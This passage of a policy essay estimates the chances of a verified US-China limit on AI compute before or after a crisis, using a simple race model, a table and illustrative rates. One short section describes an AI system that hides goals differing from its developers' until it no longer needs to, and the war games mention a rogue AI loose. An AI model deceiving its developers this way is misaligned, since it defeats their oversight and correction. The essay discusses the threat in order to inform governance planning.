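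*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that even people who see no need to halt AI development should want governments to be able to do so. It uses "off switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions needed for a coordinated halt, not the mutual threat in MACD. It also asks what emergency plans AI companies and governments need, and how they could learn the right lessons after an emergency.

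Some of this work could begin without China. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests measures such as these:

- a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research
- tracking for advanced chips
- protection for employees who report dangers
- more AI expertise inside government
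- devices that engineers could fit to existing data centres to restrict them to serving customers.

The last of these would deal directly with restarting data centres after an emergency shutdown. The 80/20 rule would give inspectors practice in telling the two uses apart, although a company that doubled its total compute could still double its research compute.

One objection to the United States slowing down first is that China might use the time to catch up. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. The American accusations of copying give this some support. But a Chinese company that copies can also develop its own methods, and the argument would weaken once China caught up.

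Other preparations would need both countries. Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control with researchers and officials. Their paper *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) describes a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, of watching for early signs of loss of control before it becomes a crisis. If the two governments agreed on a list of such signs, they would have less to argue about when one appeared. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recommends sending senior officials and technical experts together, to avoid another mismatch like the one in Geneva.

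Preparation has risks of its own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* admits that an off switch would be difficult to build, wouldn't be a complete strategy, and would carry a moderate risk of helping to lock in a bad political order. Leaders who believed they could stop at the last moment might also push AI development closer to the point of danger. Beijing might suspect the motive, since Chinese officials, according to Sullivan, naturally regard American proposals for limits as a trap. Joint work on equipment might reduce that suspicion, but it would also show each side how the other hoped to detect cheating.

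### The danger of waiting

A government that waits for a crisis is relying on getting a warning it can survive. Kokotajlo points out that a capable AI system might know that its goals differed from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needed to. Its developers would then see years of good behaviour followed by a disaster. Waiting for the first serious accident before acting would fail in that case, however quickly the two governments negotiated.

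Even if warnings come, each may be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that governments need three serious scares before they accept limits, and that each scare has a 20% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all three without a catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If each has only a 2% chance, it is about 94%. But the safest scares are also the least likely to change anyone's mind, and leaders may get used to them.

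Waiting would be more reasonable if superintelligence were decades away, or if building monitoring equipment now meant giving up something important. Both governments could pay for monitoring devices, train inspectors and rehearse an emergency call without accepting a cap. If they never needed the equipment, they would lose only the modest cost of building it.

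## How likely an agreement is before a crisis

The Plan A team doesn't expect the plan to happen. 80,000 Hours reports their estimate of 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)", and Kokotajlo says in the same interview that any major deal with China seems unlikely. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who contributed to the plan, also calls it unlikely. *AI 2040* claims only that it is "plausible enough to aim for". These people expect superintelligence within a few years. Someone who doesn't would presumably put the odds lower, since the governments would have less reason to hurry.

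### What the published estimates measure

Friedman gives a lower range for the same plan, with individual authors at 3–15%. The difference may be due to wording, because "something like it" covers more outcomes than the plan itself. Neither range has a deadline or distinguishes a deal made in calm from one made in a crisis. A deal after a disaster would presumably count, so the two governments should be less likely to adopt Plan A voluntarily than these figures suggest. On the other hand, a plain cap on large data centres might not count as "something like" Plan A, though it would be a level 4 agreement.

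The scenario's own timeline isn't evidence either, since it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend", as Kokotajlo told Lawfare.

Several other estimates from the same group assume that a deal exists. Friedman quotes a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the team's view that the plan is "probably going to work" if governments implement it well, which is a demanding condition. If the 5–20% estimate for reaching a deal and the 48% are both right, the chance of a deal that survives ten years in good condition is about 3–10%.

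The team also estimates that a secret Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of winning in one scenario, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader quotes this on the AI Futures Project's blog and objects that China could gain from signing even if its secret project failed, because the deal would still slow America down. If the reader is right, China would be more willing to sign than the team assumes, but less likely to comply.

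Kokotajlo's war games give a rough idea of whether a deal would come before or after a crisis. In about four of the hundred or so games, the two countries shut down most data centres and began to rebuild AI slowly and openly through an international consortium. All four deals came after a crisis, when a rogue AI was already loose and the United States, China or both had a secret project running. But most of the games start a few months before AI systems automate AI research, which leaves the players little time to reach a deal before a crisis.

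A forecasting question about only "a US-China AI agreement" would be too broad, because an agreement to set up another hotline could satisfy it. A question about compute sharing would have to name a limit on chips or training runs, require some way to check it, set a date, and specify whether a crisis had come first.

### A race between two events

One way to build an estimate is to treat an agreement and a crisis as two events that might each happen in any year, and to ask which comes first. "Agreement" here means verified limits on compute (level 4). Let a be the yearly rate of agreement while no crisis has happened, and c the yearly rate of crises. A rate of 0.02 means a chance of about 2% in a year. The chance that an agreement comes first within T years is

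a/(a + c) × (1 − e<sup>−(a + c)T</sup>)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose that a is 0.02, c is 0.15 and T is four years. The two rates add up to 0.17, so the chance that neither event happens in four years is e<sup>−0.68</sup>, or about 51%. That leaves 49% for one of them to happen. The agreement's share of this is 0.02/0.17, or about 12%, and 12% of 49% is about 6%.

A crisis comes before any deal about 44% of the time. If one crisis in five leads to a deal, there is another 9% chance of a deal after a crisis, although the governments might sign it after the four years end. The table varies one input at a time. All the inputs are illustrative, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

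| a | c | Years | Agreement first | Crisis first | Neither | Crisis first, then a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 4 | 6% | 44% | 51% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 4 | 14% | 41% | 45% | 8% |
| 0.005 | 0.15 | 4 | 1% | 45% | 54% | 9% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 4 | 7% | 17% | 76% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 4 | 5% | 68% | 28% | 14% |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 2 | 3% | 25% | 71% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 10 | 10% | 72% | 18% | 14% |

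The chance of an agreement before a crisis depends mostly on a, the rate of agreement. Increasing a tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, raises the chance from 1% to 14%. Increasing c, the rate of crises, sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.30, only lowers it from 7% to 5%. Even if crises were impossible, an agreement rate of 0.02 would give just an 8% chance over four years. People who disagree about how dangerous the next few years will be can therefore still agree that a voluntary deal is unlikely.

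The crisis rate matters much more for whether any deal comes before or after a crisis. If c is 0.15 and one crisis in five leads to a deal, crises produce deals at a rate of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 a year. A deal is then more likely to come before a crisis than after one only if a is above 0.03.

### Choosing the rates

In the 47 years since 1979, the United States and China are not known to have agreed on a verified limit on either's military or technological strength. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives a starting estimate of 1/49, or about 2% a year. Applied only to the three years since Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI, the rule gives 1/5, or 20% a year. The higher figure mostly reflects how short that record is, and the lower one includes decades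 in which hardly anyone proposed such a limit.

The evidence from 2026 points to the low end. No official text from the talks is known to mention a limit on compute, Washington has just tightened its controls, and Beijing is rejecting American chips. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, which would make an agreement even less likely.

The rate could be close to zero if no terms suit both governments. thezvi quotes a commentator, Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would refuse a deal that made American superiority permanent. Plan A keeps an American lead in compute, which Kokotajlo describes as a concession to the United States in return for publishing the algorithms. thezvi thinks there is probably no deal both sides would accept if Yishan is right, but he adds that many agreements have looked impossible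 for this reason until the parties signed them.

One reason for a higher estimate is that China might come to want a deal without a crisis. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe their position will improve with time. They might change their minds if they saw that America's advantage in compute would keep them behind until superintelligence arrived. He expects the United States to be harder to persuade, as it was in the worked example.

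Another reason for a higher rate is the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* calls it terse but striking, since only a few years earlier some people had expected their adversaries to put AI in or near control of nuclear launches. The two governments reached it without a crisis, but they gave up so little that it supports only a slightly higher rate for something as demanding as a cap on compute. On balance, 0.02 seems easier to defend than 0.05.

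Four of the twelve US-China episodes described earlier arguably meet the definition of a crisis: the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the aircraft collision of 2001, the pandemic, and the trade fight of October 2025. That is about 0.09 a year over 47 years, so setting c, the annual rate of crises, at 0.15 assumes that AI makes crises a little less than twice as common.

None of those four crises produced a verified limit of this kind. For zero out of four, Laplace's rule gives 1/6, close to the one in five used here, but four cases are far too few to settle the figure. Most also had nothing to do with AI. Counting only AI crises would call for a lower c, since there hasn't been one yet, and a higher chance that each leads to a deal.

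thezvi uses the pandemic to argue that a crisis can make the unthinkable normal, as when governments confined people to their homes and handed out trillions in cash. That is a fair point about what a government will do at home. It is a poor guide to a treaty, because during the same pandemic the United States and China couldn't agree on an investigation.

### Where the model fails

The formula treats every year alike. But the four years to the end of 2030 include an American presidential election that Plan A predicts will be mostly about AI, and a new president takes office in January 2029, the year of the deal in Plan A's scenario. If a is very low until then and rises sharply afterwards, almost all of the chance comes late in the period, which a four-year average hides. For limits in place by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research, the relevant figure is the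 3% in the two-year row.

The odds of an agreement and of a crisis also affect each other. An accident too small to count as a crisis could make both governments more willing to agree, while a working channel for communicating about incidents could stop an accident from becoming a crisis. A negotiation that broke down amid accusations of cheating might cause a crisis.

The most serious problem is that talks can begin before a crisis and end after it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the governments already have a draft when a crisis comes, and that a draft raises the chance of a deal from 15% to 40%. On average, one crisis in five still leads to a deal (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%), but two fifths of those deals come from drafts that the governments began voluntarily. In the example with a at 0.02, the chance of a deal after a crisis is 9%, and about 3.5 percentage points of that would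 come from negotiations that started before the crisis. Adding them to the 6% chance of an agreement before any crisis gives about 9% for deals that began voluntarily, against about 5% for deals that a crisis both started and finished. Which kind of deal is more likely therefore depends on whether deals are classified by when the governments start to negotiate or when they sign.

A conditional agreement would make the distinction between agreeing before a crisis and agreeing after one even less clear. Vitalik Buterin, quoted by thezvi, suggests that people who disagree about AI should settle in advance which events would justify a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Those who think the danger is exaggerated can accept because they expect the events never to happen. Buterin was writing about the two camps in the debate over Plan A, but two governments could similarly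 sign a ceiling on compute that took effect only after certain events, and install the monitoring equipment in the meantime.

thezvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone should expect the parties to honour it, since developers have already rushed past many things that people once called red lines. Between governments there would be the further problem that each might dispute whether a trigger had occurred. Unemployment is easy to measure, but an AI system's escape from control is not. Still, Washington might find a ceiling that it expects never to apply much easier to sign than one that starts next year.

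### Signs that should change the estimate

Steps that cost a government something deserve more weight than friendly statements. These would justify a higher a:

- a joint technical group on verification, with engineers as well as diplomats
- an official text from both governments that mentions compute, data centres or training runs
- a pilot inspection, in which each side visits one civilian data centre of the other's
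- a Chinese register of all the advanced chips in the country, smuggled ones included
- an American law that limits how much compute companies may spend on research.

A Chinese register would be especially informative, because Beijing can't show inspectors chips it hasn't found. An American law would matter partly for its effect on China. Kokotajlo thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already made sacrifices at home, instead of racing as fast as it could while offering to stop.

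Progress on inspection equipment would also make an agreement more likely. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself judges that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. One device to watch for is a sealed auditing machine that Chinese inspectors would bring to an American company's data centre. AI systems on the machine would examine the company's activity and report only whether anyone had broken the rules. The inspectors would then destroy the machine so that it couldn't carry secrets back to China. A successful public test, in which each side tried to cheat the other's machine, would weaken one of the main objections to inspection.

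New chip restrictions should usually lower *a*. Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, partly because of chip smuggling. But the chip tracking in the Chip Security Act would be a better sign than the AI Overwatch Act's ban on sales. It would also be a bad sign if the trade truce ended on 10 January 2027 without a replacement, or if there were a long gap in the AI dialogue.

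How far a single sign should move the estimate depends on how surprising it would be if relations were poor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that relations are cold, in which case a is 0.01, and a 20% chance that they are warm, in which case a is 0.06. The average a is then 0.02. Suppose also that the chance of the governments setting up a joint verification group within a year is 10% if relations are cold and 50% if they are warm. If they set one up, the chance that relations are warm rises to 56% and the average a to about 0.038, which is above the 0.03 at which a deal before a crisis becomes more likely than one after it. If the year passes without a group, the average a falls only to about 0.016, because most observers hadn't expected one.
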